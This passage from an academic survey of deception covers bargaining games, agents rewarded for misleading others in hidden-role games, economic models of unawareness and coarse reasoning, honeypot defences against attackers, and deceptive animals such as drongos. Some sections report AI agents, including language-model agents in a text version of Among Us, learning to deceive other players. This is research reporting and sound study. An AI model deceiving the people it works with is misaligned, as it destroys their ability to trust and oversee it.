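| Incentive | The deceptive plan is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other plan | Bob recovers the cost of his opening offer in later rounds |
| False belief | During some part of the game, the target gives a wrong type at least as much probability as the true one | Alice thinks Bob is probably a random sender |
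| Effect on behaviour | Because of the false belief, the target acts in a way that is worse for her and better for the deceiver | She accepts low offers that she could have bargained up |
| Greater depth | The deceiver reasons more deeply than the target, so she remains unaware of the deception | Bob is at depth 2 and Alice is at depth 1 |

If the players reason more deeply, the false belief can be about someone's beliefs. For example, an enemy may want the target to think that he is her friend and that he believes she is his friend.

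The condition on behaviour is hard to check. The ideal test would compare what Alice did with what she would have done if she had reasoned deeply enough to see through Bob. She can't make that comparison, so Alon and colleagues instead use the difference between what she received and what she expected. This substitute is imperfect because a random sender who happened to make several low offers would also give her less than she expected.

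Alon and colleagues conclude from these conditions that deception requires theory of mind. The conclusion depends heavily on the condition about depth, which makes a difference in theory of mind part of the definition. Suppose Bob had copied his sequence of offers from a friend without knowing why it works. Alice would hold the same false belief and lose the same amount of money, but by this definition Bob would not have deceived her.

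The distinction between manipulation and deception is also unclear for the simplest targets. Alon and colleagues say that someone who puts a coin on a rod into a vending machine, and pulls it out again once the can drops, has manipulated the machine. They reserve "deception" for manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. Yet they also call Alice deceptive when she rejects offers to make a depth-0 sender raise them, although such a sender has no model of her that could be wrong.

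### Learning to deceive in hidden-role games

In the bargaining game, the researchers gave the deceiver a complete description of how the target thinks. Agents can also learn to estimate how their actions look to others. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained neural networks to do this in a game inspired by Werewolf and Among Us, in which players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

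The main version has four blue players, one red and one green. The blue players know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player has to find the general and shoot him, while the green player collects wood. Only the red player can see which team the others are on. Each player sees only a few tiles around it. The players can't talk, so they have to judge each other by how they move and whom they shoot.

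Aitchison and colleagues gave the red player a bonus for actions that would mislead observers about its role. For an action a, the program estimates

ρ = P(a | true role) ÷ Σ P(role) P(a | role),

where P(role) is the probability that the observer currently gives each role. This is the factor by which an observer who follows Bayes' rule would multiply her probability for the player's true role. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the truth look less likely.

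Suppose a blue player knows only how many players each team has, so she gives any other player a 20 per cent chance of being red, 20 per cent of being green and 60 per cent of being blue. If the red player shoots in the general's direction, which a red player would do 50 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, ρ is 0.5 ÷ 0.14, or 3.6. Her probability that the player is red rises to 71 per cent, and the bonus is −1.3. If the red player instead chops wood, which a green player would do 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, ρ is 0.45. Her probability for red falls to 9 per cent, and the bonus is +0.8.

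These estimates require depth 2, because they depend on what the observer thinks the player knows. A shot at the general gives red away only if blue realises that red can see him. Modelling everything that blue thinks red has seen would take a lot of computation, so the network instead directly predicts what the observer would expect this player to do in each of the three roles.

The bonus made red harder to identify. By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 when the red player had no bonus and 0.617 when it did. A blue player who relied only on the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659, so the deceived players seem to have done worse than if they had watched nothing. The result is uncertain because the 95 per cent margins of error are 0.07 and 0.08, and each group had only four training runs.

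Red gained much less in the game itself. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss counts −10 and a win counts 10, so it still lost most games. Changing a target's beliefs does little for a deceiver if the target's actions don't depend much on those beliefs or don't matter much to the deceiver.

The red players learned to deceive only when they received the bonus, but the green players learned to deceive without ever receiving one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red had learned to pass for green, blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its role to survive.

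During training, the part of these agents' network that estimated other players' views learned from those players' actual predictions, which a real deceiver could not see. Training took a lot of computation, with eight runs of 300 million moves each taking five days. The researchers could then discard that part of the network because training it had already shaped how the agents played, so in this case the simulation required no computation during play.

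Language models can deceive in this kind of game without a bonus designed for that purpose. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game in which language-model agents deceived other players over long stretches of play as a consequence of the game's objectives. We can't tell from the agents' behaviour alone whether they were simulating the other players.

### When the model is wrong

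A deceiver's model can be useful without being very accurate. In the repeated poker game, Bob averages a whole pot when he correctly predicts whether Alice will call, and half a pot when he is wrong. If he is right a fraction q of the time, he averages 0.5 + 0.5q pots. If he is right more than half the time, this beats the 0.75 pots he could get by bluffing at random.

That calculation assumes Alice isn't exploiting his mistakes. If she knows how his model works, she can call whenever it predicts a fold and fold whenever it predicts a call. He would then average only half a pot, which is less than he would make without a model.

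Alice can also make herself unpredictable. In the poker game, calling half of Bob's bets at random protects her even from a perfect model. The same defence would lose her money in the bargaining game every time she rejected an offer at random.

Errors about the target's starting beliefs can ruin an otherwise sound plan. Suppose Alice thinks only 2 per cent of senders are random, with the rest split evenly between the self-interested kinds. An opening offer of 0.6 then raises her probability that the sender is random to only 30 per cent, rather than 91. Bob has given up half a unit of money, and she still thinks he is probably self-interested and worth bargaining with.

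In the simulations, the deceiver can't make this mistake, because it knows Alice's starting beliefs, her list of types and the rule by which she chooses. A deceiver without this information would have to infer it from her behaviour, and 12 rounds of accepting and rejecting offers wouldn't reveal much. It would also have to allow for any defence she had, such as the check for suspicious patterns that Alon and colleagues later give her. Simulating the target's belief updates therefore seems to take little effort largely because the deceiver doesn't have to learn about the target first.

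### Keeping the model current

Even an accurate model of the target goes out of date unless the deceiver knows what the target has since learned. In the tiger game, Bob can't hear what Alice hears, so he has to allow for everything she might have heard. Each round has six possible combinations of growls and creaks, which makes 7,776 possible histories after five rounds. Many of these histories would leave an ideal reasoner with the same belief, so Bob can group them together. He can't safely do this if Alice is forgetful or gives more weight to what she heard last.

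Alice may also learn from sources that Bob doesn't know about. If a friend explains bluffing to her between games, Bob's model of her will be out of date. He can correct it once its predictions start to fail, but he has to lose some hands before he notices, and she may change again in the meantime.

This makes simulation most promising where the deceiver can see most of what the target sees, as in a card game played in one sitting, or can check directly what she believes, as the Allies could by reading German messages. A fraudster who writes to thousands of strangers can do neither, and modeling each of them separately would take far more effort than the average reply is worth.

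## The view that deception works through what the target has not conceived or does not tell apart

A deceiver doesn't have to model each target separately if many of them share a blind spot. At the California casino where someone watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling, the trick would work on any player who had never thought of such a hole, however well that player reasoned about bluffs. Other targets know every possibility but treat some situations as the same when they would do better to distinguish them. In both cases the deceiver exploits how the target describes the situation, and it may not matter how many steps the target can reason within that description.

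### Uncertainty and unawareness

*Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A poker player who wonders whether her opponent's hand is strong is uncertain, because she has both possibilities in mind and can give each a probability. A player who has never thought of a hole in the ceiling is unaware of it. She hasn't given it a probability of zero, since that would mean she had considered it and ruled it out.

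Economists usually model uncertainty with a single list of possible states of the world. An event, such as the ceiling having a hole, is the set of states in which it is true. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed in 1998 that, under a few plausible assumptions, nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

To see why, suppose Alice is unaware of the hole. She is then also unaware that she is unaware of it. Someone who is unaware of a fact doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. So Alice doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of the hole. But she could never know that she is unaware of the hole, because she would have to think of the hole to know this. That is true in every state on the list, and in standard models people know whatever is true in every state. So Alice knows that she doesn't know that she is unaware of the hole, which is a contradiction.

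In symbols, let U(E) be the states in which she is unaware of event E, K(E) the states in which she knows it, and S the whole list. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

The last set is empty, so there is no state in which she is unaware of E. Replacing knowledge with probabilities doesn't change this, because people in a probability model are also certain of whatever is true in every state.

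### Several descriptions of one situation

In 2006, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed using several lists of possible states of the world, from less to more detailed, and letting each person reason only with the list they can conceive of. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value by $20, and that the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. The buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise their value by $20, and knows that the owner has never thought of it.

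| Possibilities on the list | Who reasons with it |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | Only the analyst |
| Lawsuit | The owner |
| Innovation | The buyer |
| Neither | The owner as the buyer imagines him, and the buyer as the owner imagines her |

If the buyer offers $100 a share, the owner is glad to sell because he thinks the shares are worth at most $100, and the buyer is glad to buy because she thinks they are worth at least $100. In the betting game that Brocas and colleagues studied, an opponent's willingness to bet was a warning, but here the other's willingness to trade is not, because each thinks the other sees $100 as exactly the right price. Each expects to profit from the other's ignorance, and neither can work out by further reasoning that the other expects the same.

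Games need a similar change. An ordinary game tree shows every move that anyone could make, and all the players are aware of the whole tree. A game with unawareness has several trees, some of which leave out moves or players. In an example by Feinberg that Schipper recounts, a baker has to deliver pastries to a café on Monday. That morning the café owner notices roadworks that will probably delay her. He believes she is unaware of them and can decide whether to call her. Her assistant noticed the roadworks on Sunday and may have emailed her, but the café owner has never thought of the assistant. His tree contains the roadworks and his own call but not the assistant, so he is sure, perhaps wrongly, that the baker will learn of the roadworks only if he tells her.

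Unawareness also creates a problem for the view that a rational target cannot be systematically fooled. That view assumes that the target knows the deceiver's strategy, perhaps from long experience. Schipper points out that players cannot have learned how others use a move they themselves have never thought of. Even if they discover the move during play, it is unclear how they would immediately know what to expect next.

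### Unravelling

Sellers who can prove the quality of their goods often have to, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose an inspector grades used cars from 1 to 5 and gives each seller a certificate. All grades are equally common, and a car is worth its grade in thousands of dollars. A seller can show the certificate or say nothing, but he can't forge it. A buyer who sees no certificate pays what she thinks such cars are worth on average.

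If every seller said nothing, the buyer would pay 3. Sellers with cars of grades 4 and 5 would then do better to show their certificates. That leaves grades 1 to 3 among the silent sellers, so the price of an uncertified car falls, and the same reasoning applies again at the lower price.

| Price of a car with no certificate | Sellers who gain by showing one | Grades left among the silent |
|---|---|---|
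| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |

In the end, only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing his certificate, so the buyer infers that a seller who doesn't show one has the worst car. Economists call this argument unravelling. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) explain in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* that it requires some caution from the buyer, because a rational but optimistic buyer might at first take an uncertified car to be one of the best. To exclude such beliefs, they require each player to give some probability to everything the other player might still reasonably do.

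Now suppose some of the cars have been in a flood, which halves their value, and a second certificate can prove that a car has stayed dry. If the buyer knows about flood damage, the same argument applies. Sellers of dry cars show the second certificate, so she infers that a car without one is damaged. She pays 2 for a damaged car of grade 4.

A buyer who has never thought of flood damage sees a certificate for grade 4 and pays 4. She infers nothing from the seller's silence about floods, because she doesn't notice it. Sellers of dry cars won't tell her about floods either, since she already assumes their cars are undamaged and they would gain nothing.

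The seller of the damaged car gains 2 without having to outwit the buyer about floods, because she does not reason about them. Reasoning more deeply about the grade would not help her, since asking why he showed one certificate would never lead her to the other. His silence is deceptive by Sobel's definition because he could have admitted the damage.

Hiding an attribute that the buyer has not conceived of works less well if the attribute can also raise the product's value. Heifetz and colleagues describe a good whose extra attribute makes a high-quality version better and a low-quality version worse. A seller with a high-quality version will mention the attribute, while one with a low-quality version will keep quiet. The low-quality seller's profit then depends on the buyer not having heard about the attribute from the high-quality seller.

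### Too much trust in silence

Buyers can also trust silence too much when they know exactly which fact a seller is leaving out. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unravelling with 324 people over 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver for a more accurate one.

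Senders reported about 95 per cent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 45 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s, so the average hidden number was about 1.7. Receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 gained by hiding it. The receivers guessed as if they had followed the unravelling argument for only about one step.

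After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the players to estimate what others had done. On average, the players were accurate about what receivers guessed but not about what senders hid. In the sessions without feedback, players thought senders had reported just over a quarter of the 2s, when the true share was above 40 per cent. Many of the players who switched between roles were shrewd as senders and naive as receivers. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce receivers' losses as a percentage of what they could have earned.

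When players learned the true number after every round, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. But a summary of how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust silence only if they find out quickly and repeatedly what the sender withheld. Someone who buys a house or a car every ten years doesn't get feedback often enough to learn this.

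The receivers in this experiment lost about half a point by trusting silence, and they could learn to avoid the loss. The buyer of the flooded car can't start learning this way until something makes her think of floods.

### An experiment with an unknown feature

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested whether unawareness stops unravelling. About 800 students in California and China played 15 rounds of a trading game in which a good had a quality of 2 or 3. The seller knew the quality and could reveal it, hint at it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The buyer then chose to buy one to four units, and the seller earned $4 per unit.

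In the sixteenth round, the good might also have a special feature, which was useful to the buyer only if the quality was 3. In some sessions, the experimenters told both players about the feature. In the others, they told only the seller, and explained that the buyer had no idea of the feature and would learn of it only if the seller's message mentioned it.

| Good | Buyer's best purchase if she knows everything | Buyer's best purchase if she knows only the quality |
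|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 with the feature | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Quality 2 without it | 2 units | 2 units |
| Quality 3 without it | 3 units | 3 units |
| Quality 3 with it | 4 units | 3 units |

The important case is a good of quality 2 with the feature. A seller who mentions the feature should sell one unit and earn $4. If he doesn't mention it, an unaware buyer who works out the quality will buy two units, which earns him $8 and lowers her payoff from $14 to $8. In this case, the theory predicts full unravelling if the buyer knows about the feature, and that the seller won't mention the feature if she doesn't.

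| Result for quality 2 with the feature | Both players told | Only the seller told |
|---|---|---|
| Full unravelling | 53% | 27% |
| Seller mentioned the feature | 79% | 70% |
| Buyer bought one unit | 63% | 29% |

Unravelling was about half as common when the buyer was unaware at the start, as the theory predicts, but not for the reason the theory gives. The theory predicts that sellers will keep quiet, but 70 per cent of them mentioned the feature, which was not significantly different from the other sessions. Buyers' choices did differ significantly. Even if every buyer who bought one unit had heard about the feature, only about 41 per cent of those who heard about it chose correctly. Li and Schipper conclude that sellers naively raised the subject and that the news confused the buyers.

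Some sellers may not have realised that the buyer was unaware of the feature. In interviews after the first Chinese sessions, Li and Schipper learned that sellers had overlooked the paragraph explaining this. They split the paragraph up and added a reminder, and in later Chinese sessions the share of these sellers who mentioned the feature fell from 85 to about 63 per cent. Most still gave up an advantage that the experimenters had pointed out to them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people exploit unawareness, but it does show that people may respond badly when they first hear of something new.

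### What a contract leaves out

An employer may also gain by telling a prospective employee about an event she has never thought of. Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, models a firm's owner who wants to hire a manager and can't observe how hard she works. He knows of events she hasn't thought of, such as the recall of a dangerous product, and chooses which to mention in her contract.

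An owner can hire a worker for less by leaving out of the contract an event she has not thought of. Suppose she would take a job that pays $100,000, and there is a 10 per cent chance of such an event. The owner can offer $100,000 for every outcome she can foresee and nothing for any other. She thinks the job pays $100,000, but on average it pays $90,000.

Mentioning a possible event, such as a recall, can reduce what the owner has to pay the manager to work hard. Suppose hard work is as unpleasant to her as losing $10,000. If it raises the chance of good sales from 50 to 60 per cent, a bonus for good sales has to be at least $100,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If it also cuts the chance of a recall from 52 to 2 per cent, a $20,000 bonus for avoiding a recall is enough. A manager who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept a large uncertain bonus, so the smaller bonus saves the owner money.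 Hiding the possibility of a recall would save him little, because a recall is unlikely if she works hard.

The owner therefore mentions events that are unlikely but reveal a lot about the worker's effort, and leaves out those that are likely and reveal little. Auster shows that under fairly weak conditions the worker has no reason to be suspicious. The contract makes the best use of every event she can think of, so it is what she would expect a sensible owner to offer.

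Competition can remove the owner's advantage. If several owners want the same manager, one can win her by mentioning an event that the others have hidden and offering better terms. Auster finds that with enough competitors, the manager learns everything in the only symmetric equilibrium. But competition does not always have this effect. Schipper describes a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao in which two sellers compete for consumers who have never thought of a product's harmful side effect. Both sellers may keep quiet, because mentioning the side effect could shrink the market for both.

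### Knowing only the average

A target can be aware of every possibility and still be easy to deceive if her knowledge of other people is coarse. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people face too many situations to gather evidence about each one, so, like statisticians, they rely on averages over many of them.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) turn this view into a theory in *Towards a Theory of Deception*. The target sorts situations into groups and knows only how each type of person behaves on average within a group. These averages are correct, and she applies Bayes' rule to them. The deceiver behaves unusually in the situation that matters, but she interprets his behaviour as typical of the whole group.

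Their example, which uses the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact, can be applied to haggling. Suppose a quarter of the people Alice meets are sincere and like to make eye contact. The rest are manipulative, find eye contact slightly unpleasant and make it only when they have something to gain. Four in five of her encounters are small talk. In the rest, she is haggling with a seller who says he can't go any lower. She accepts his price if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be sincere.

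| Out of 100 encounters | Sincere people who look her in the eye | Manipulative people who look her in the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 80 involve small talk | 20 | 0 |
| 20 involve haggling | 5 | 15 |
| All 100 | 25 | 15 |

Alice knows only the totals. Of the 40 people who look her in the eye, 25 are sincere, so she puts the chance that the seller is sincere at 62.5 per cent and accepts his price. But every seller looks her in the eye, so the chance is really 25 per cent. This shows that a target's estimate can be accurate across all her encounters but wrong whenever money is at stake.

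The trick works if haggling makes up at most a third of her encounters. Above that share, manipulative people look her in the eye so often that she no longer finds eye contact reassuring. If she kept separate statistics for haggling, she would refuse whenever all sellers looked her in the eye, and in equilibrium manipulative sellers would gain nothing from eye contact.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and underestimate the effect of the situation. In a 1977 experiment, some people made up difficult quiz questions and others tried to answer them. Those answering concluded that they knew less than the questioners, although the questioners had chosen questions from their own areas of knowledge. Alice similarly attributes the seller's eye contact to sincerity and ignores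 his interest in selling her something.

The journal version, *A Theory of Deception* (2010), applies the approach to a bargaining problem and derives a deceptive tactic that is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational.

### Telling the truth until it matters

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used their radios to send Moscow accurate and important information. The Germans presumably hoped that Moscow would then believe a false message at a decisive moment. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses this case to introduce a laboratory game similar to Sobel's model of friends and enemies.

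The game has 20 rounds. In each, a sender learns whether the answer is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it, and the receiver names a number between 0 and 1. The receiver loses the square of the error, and a human sender gains the same amount. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders are machines that always tell the truth. Human senders must lie in about half the rounds but choose which ones. Receivers know this, and after every round they learn whether the message was true.

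A receiver who thinks coarsely assumes that a human is equally likely to lie or tell the truth in every round, so each true message makes the sender look more like a machine.

| True messages so far | Chance that the sender is a machine | Expected chance that the next message is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |

In the fifth round, the receiver names a number only 0.1 away from the message. If the message is a lie, the error is 0.9 and the sender gains 5 × 0.81, or about 4.1. If the receiver had already caught the sender lying, it would have answered one-half and the sender would have gained only 1.25. Over the first five rounds against such a receiver, a sender who waits until the fifth round to lie earns 4.4, compared with about 2.4 for one who lies in the first.

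About 27 per cent of senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, and they earned more than other human senders. This could not happen in equilibrium. If these deceivers outnumbered the senders who were still telling the truth in the fifth round, receivers would expect a lie and deceivers would do better to be honest. The published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), adds that most receivers showed no caution in the fifth round if the sender had not lied before.

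A model in which three-quarters of the players reason coarsely and the rest are rational fits most of these results. It also fits the sessions with fewer machines or a more heavily weighted fifth round, where the tactic was about as common. But that mix of players can't explain why only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic when the game stopped after the fifth round. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people are less likely to expect others to reason naively when the important round comes last. If so, the senders were thinking about how receivers draw conclusions, not just using the tactic out of habit.

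### An attacker who does not tell two machines apart

In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) simulated deception whose target is an attacker on a computer network. The attacker's description is coarse because she does not know that the network contains honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to attract and study intruders.

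In the introductory example, a defender is either active or passive, and the attacker initially gives each type a probability of one-half. An active defender fights back on a critical computer but not on a honeypot, while a passive one never fights back. The attacker has broken into a honeypot, and the defender does nothing.

An attacker who knows that she is on a honeypot learns nothing about the defender from the lack of resistance, because both kinds of defender would do nothing there. An attacker who does not distinguish the two kinds of computer thinks an active defender would do nothing only half the time. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the defender is passive rises from one-half to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. She attributes the lack of resistance to a passive defender, when it is due to her being on a honeypot.

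Shinde and Doshi also gave some attackers confirmation bias, which made them underweight evidence against their existing beliefs. In an extended example, the attacker starts out thinking there is a one-third chance that the defender is active, then sees the defender plant a decoy, which only an active defender would do. Under the model's assumptions, an unbiased attacker would raise her probability to 74 per cent, while one with confirmation bias would raise it to only 60 per cent.

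In 100 simulated attacks of each kind, attackers who could recognize a honeypot left after 2.4 steps on average. Attackers with both biases stayed for 6.3 steps and used four different techniques instead of about one, which gave the defender more to study. No humans took part, so the result shows only that the defence works on attackers who think as the model assumes. Many real intruders have heard of honeypots, are uncertain whether they are on one, and might grow suspicious when they meet no resistance.

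### How much the deceiver still needs to know

These methods appear to need much less computation than nested reasoning. The seller of the flooded car only has to keep quiet, and he doesn't need to know whether the buyer has thought of floods. If she has, she pays 2 whether he admits the damage or says nothing, so he loses nothing by keeping quiet. But he could give her the idea by assuring her that the car has no water damage, so he has to avoid such remarks.

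The saving is smaller when the deceiver has to design something around the gap. Auster assumes that the owner knows exactly what the manager is unaware of. If the owner is wrong and she has heard of product recalls, she will see that the contract pays her nothing after one and may turn it down. The café owner could make the same mistake about the baker, because he has never thought of her assistant. The seller who looks Alice in the eye also has to know that she relies on eye contact and doesn't treat haggling as a special case.

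An agent may fail to deceive a target even when it knows exactly what the target is unaware of. Li and Schipper told sellers what the buyer was unaware of, and most sellers mentioned it anyway. To exploit the buyer's unawareness, a seller has to imagine how the game looks to someone who doesn't know what the seller knows. This seems to be difficult, although it takes only one step of reasoning about the buyer.

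Shinde and Doshi's defender used nested reasoning. It reasoned at depth 3 about an attacker at depth 2, and calculating its plan took about 16 minutes on an ordinary computer. Shinde and Doshi compared different attackers but not different defenders, so it is unclear whether a defender that did nothing on honeypots would have done as well.

The advantage can also disappear suddenly. A friend's question about floods is enough to make the buyer aware of them, and the seller can't make her unaware again. If he raises the subject himself, she may also ask why, as Heifetz and colleagues point out. When the advantage comes instead from reasoning more steps ahead than the target, a deceiver whose target has caught up can at least try to reason one step further.

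But a hint doesn't necessarily lead the target to the right conclusion. Most of Li and Schipper's buyers chose badly after they heard about the feature. Coarse reasoning may be even harder to correct, because the target already knows about every possibility and has to start keeping separate statistics. When Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders wanted to mislead them, it made little difference in the first two games, though receivers learned something in later ones.

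The German radio deception depended on Moscow not finding out who controlled the transmitters. Leopold Trepper, the captured leader of the Red Orchestra, pretended to cooperate with the Gestapo and then got a message to Moscow explaining that the Gestapo controlled the transmitters.

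## Whether a deceiver needs a model of the target at all

The seller of the flooded car needs to know very little about the buyer. Some biologists argue that a deceiver can deceive without any model of the target's mind. If a behaviour benefits an animal or program because it gives others false beliefs, natural selection or reward can make that behaviour common, even if the animal or program doesn't represent those beliefs.

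A female common cuckoo lays her eggs in other birds' nests, and biologists have suggested that her call distracts the owners by mimicking a sparrowhawk, which preys on them. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played recordings to oriental reed warblers, which left their nests more often after a female cuckoo's call than after the call of a male cuckoo or a dove. If emptying the nest helps more cuckoo eggs survive, the call will spread, even if cuckoos have no idea what warblers believe.

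The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner took the opposite view in 1983. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that a deceiver must understand that others can have false beliefs, because he treats the other's false belief as a step in his own plan. The earlier conjecture about repeated poker adds the practical argument that a deceiver with no model of the target can't predict how she will learn from her mistakes, so his tricks should eventually stop working.

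These arguments answer different questions. One is whether the cuckoo's call counts as deception, which depends partly on the definition of deception. The others are factual questions about whether such a trick keeps working once targets adapt, and whether an observer could distinguish it from a trick that relies on a model of the target.

### Deception without intent

Sarkadi and colleagues define deception in a way that excludes a cuckoo with no intention of changing anyone's beliefs. Alon and colleagues would also exclude her unless she reasoned more deeply than the target warbler.

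Ward and colleagues' definition depends on behaviour, so it leaves more room for deceivers that don't model their targets. To test for intention, they ask whether the deceiver would still act the same way if the desired effect were going to happen anyway. A cuckoo whose call is inherited and doesn't depend on what the warblers do would still call if they had already left the nest, so she fails the test. An animal that has learned to give false alarms because they bring it food would eventually stop if the food came without them, so it passes. By this standard, a learned trick can be intentional even if the animal has no theory of mind.

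The choice of definition doesn't change what happens to the warbler, but it can mislead someone trying to prevent deception. If they define deception as intentional, they may try to remove an intention the agent never had, which won't help.

### The fork-tailed drongo

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, repeatedly deceives animals that learn from experience. Flower, Gribble and Ridley studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014). Drongos spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call and the other animals flee to cover. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight, then take what the animal leaves behind. Stolen food makes up 23 per cent of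 drongos' diet by weight.

The other animals have good reason to keep listening. The honest alarms let them spend less time watching for predators and find more food.

Researchers have recorded 51 types of call in drongos' false alarms, 45 of which copy the alarms of other species. An individual drongo uses 17 types on average. To test whether the copies work better than a drongo's own alarm, Flower and colleagues gave food to 20 babblers and played recordings of the calls to each one. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after a copy of a babbler's or a starling's alarm than after a drongo's own alarm, and the two copies worked about equally well. Drongos nevertheless tend to copy the species they are stealing from, perhaps as a rule of thumb.

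In a second experiment, each of 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. The babblers' response weakened when all three alarms were the same, but not when the third was different.

In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target, wild drongos changed their call about 74 per cent of the time, and more often after a failure. Drongos that changed their call after a failure were also more likely to get the food than those that repeated it. This last result is less secure because it comes from only 60 attempts and just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The drongos also chose when to change their call, so cleverer drongos may have changed more often and been better at stealing for other reasons.

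A drongo could do all this without realising that the babbler has become suspicious. In *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies* (Yong, 2014), Nathan Emery, who studies animal intelligence, proposes that the drongo follows a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule, repeating a call that worked and replacing one that failed. Flower also favours a simple explanation, saying, "I don't think drongos intentionally manipulate the minds of other animals".

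Such rules can work well, as an invented example shows. Suppose a babbler flees 80 per cent of the time from a call that differs from the last one, 50 per cent when it hears the same call twice in a row, and 20 per cent for further repeats.

| Drongo's rule | Attempts that succeed in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always use the same call | 20% |
| Change the call after each failure | 57% |
| Change the call after every attempt | 80% |

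The drongo does best here by changing its call every time, and it doesn't need to notice whether the last attempt succeeded. A drongo with a perfect model of the babbler could not do better.

A deceiver without a model can therefore keep fooling some targets that learn, depending on what they learn. Flower and colleagues warn that babblers may eventually get used to all of a drongo's calls, and that animals able to recognise individual drongos could stop trusting those that lie most. Siberian jays judge warnings by who gives them. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports that neighbouring jays sometimes intrude on a group's territory and give false warnings to get at food, but the residents often ignore them. When Cunha and Griesser played recorded warnings, residents fled sooner on hearing former group members than on hearing neighbours or strangers.

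To be believed, an intruding jay would have to sound like a former member of the group; changing the type of warning wouldn't help. Trial and error might never produce this imitation, but a jay with a model of how residents decide whom to trust could see the need for it.

### Mind-reading and behaviour-reading

Biologists have argued about cases like the drongo's for decades. Byrne and Whiten introduced the term "tactical deception" for behaviour that an animal normally uses honestly but sometimes uses to mislead. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example of a raven that appears to hide food while others watch but keeps it in its beak. The raven might understand that the onlookers will form a false belief, or it might only have learned that they then search in the wrong place.

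It can be hard even to establish that a call is deceptive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently false alarms became more common when competition for food was high, as one would expect if the monkeys used them to get food. But the calls may be general alerts or signs of distress.

To test for mind-reading, experimenters try to change only what a competitor knows. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes an experiment by Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee saw where someone hid food. The chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if a dominant chimpanzee had not also seen where it was hidden.

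Sceptics reply that the low-ranking chimpanzee may only be reading behaviour. It could follow a rule, like the one in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, that another animal will approach an item if its eyes are open and its body faces the item. This is hard to distinguish from reasoning about what the competitor sees, because changing what the competitor sees usually also changes something visible about the competitor.

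Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to remove such cues. Ravens hide food and steal what other ravens have hidden. When the ravens in this experiment could see others through a window, they hid their food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding place. The researchers then covered the windows and taught each raven to look through a peephole to see where a person was hiding food in the next room. Finally, they opened a peephole and played raven sounds from the next room, which was empty.

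When a peephole was open, the nine ravens hid their food faster and returned to it less often than when the windows were covered and the peepholes shut. They could not see a competitor, so they had no gaze to read, and they had never seen another raven at a peephole. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens drew on their own experience of looking through the hole.

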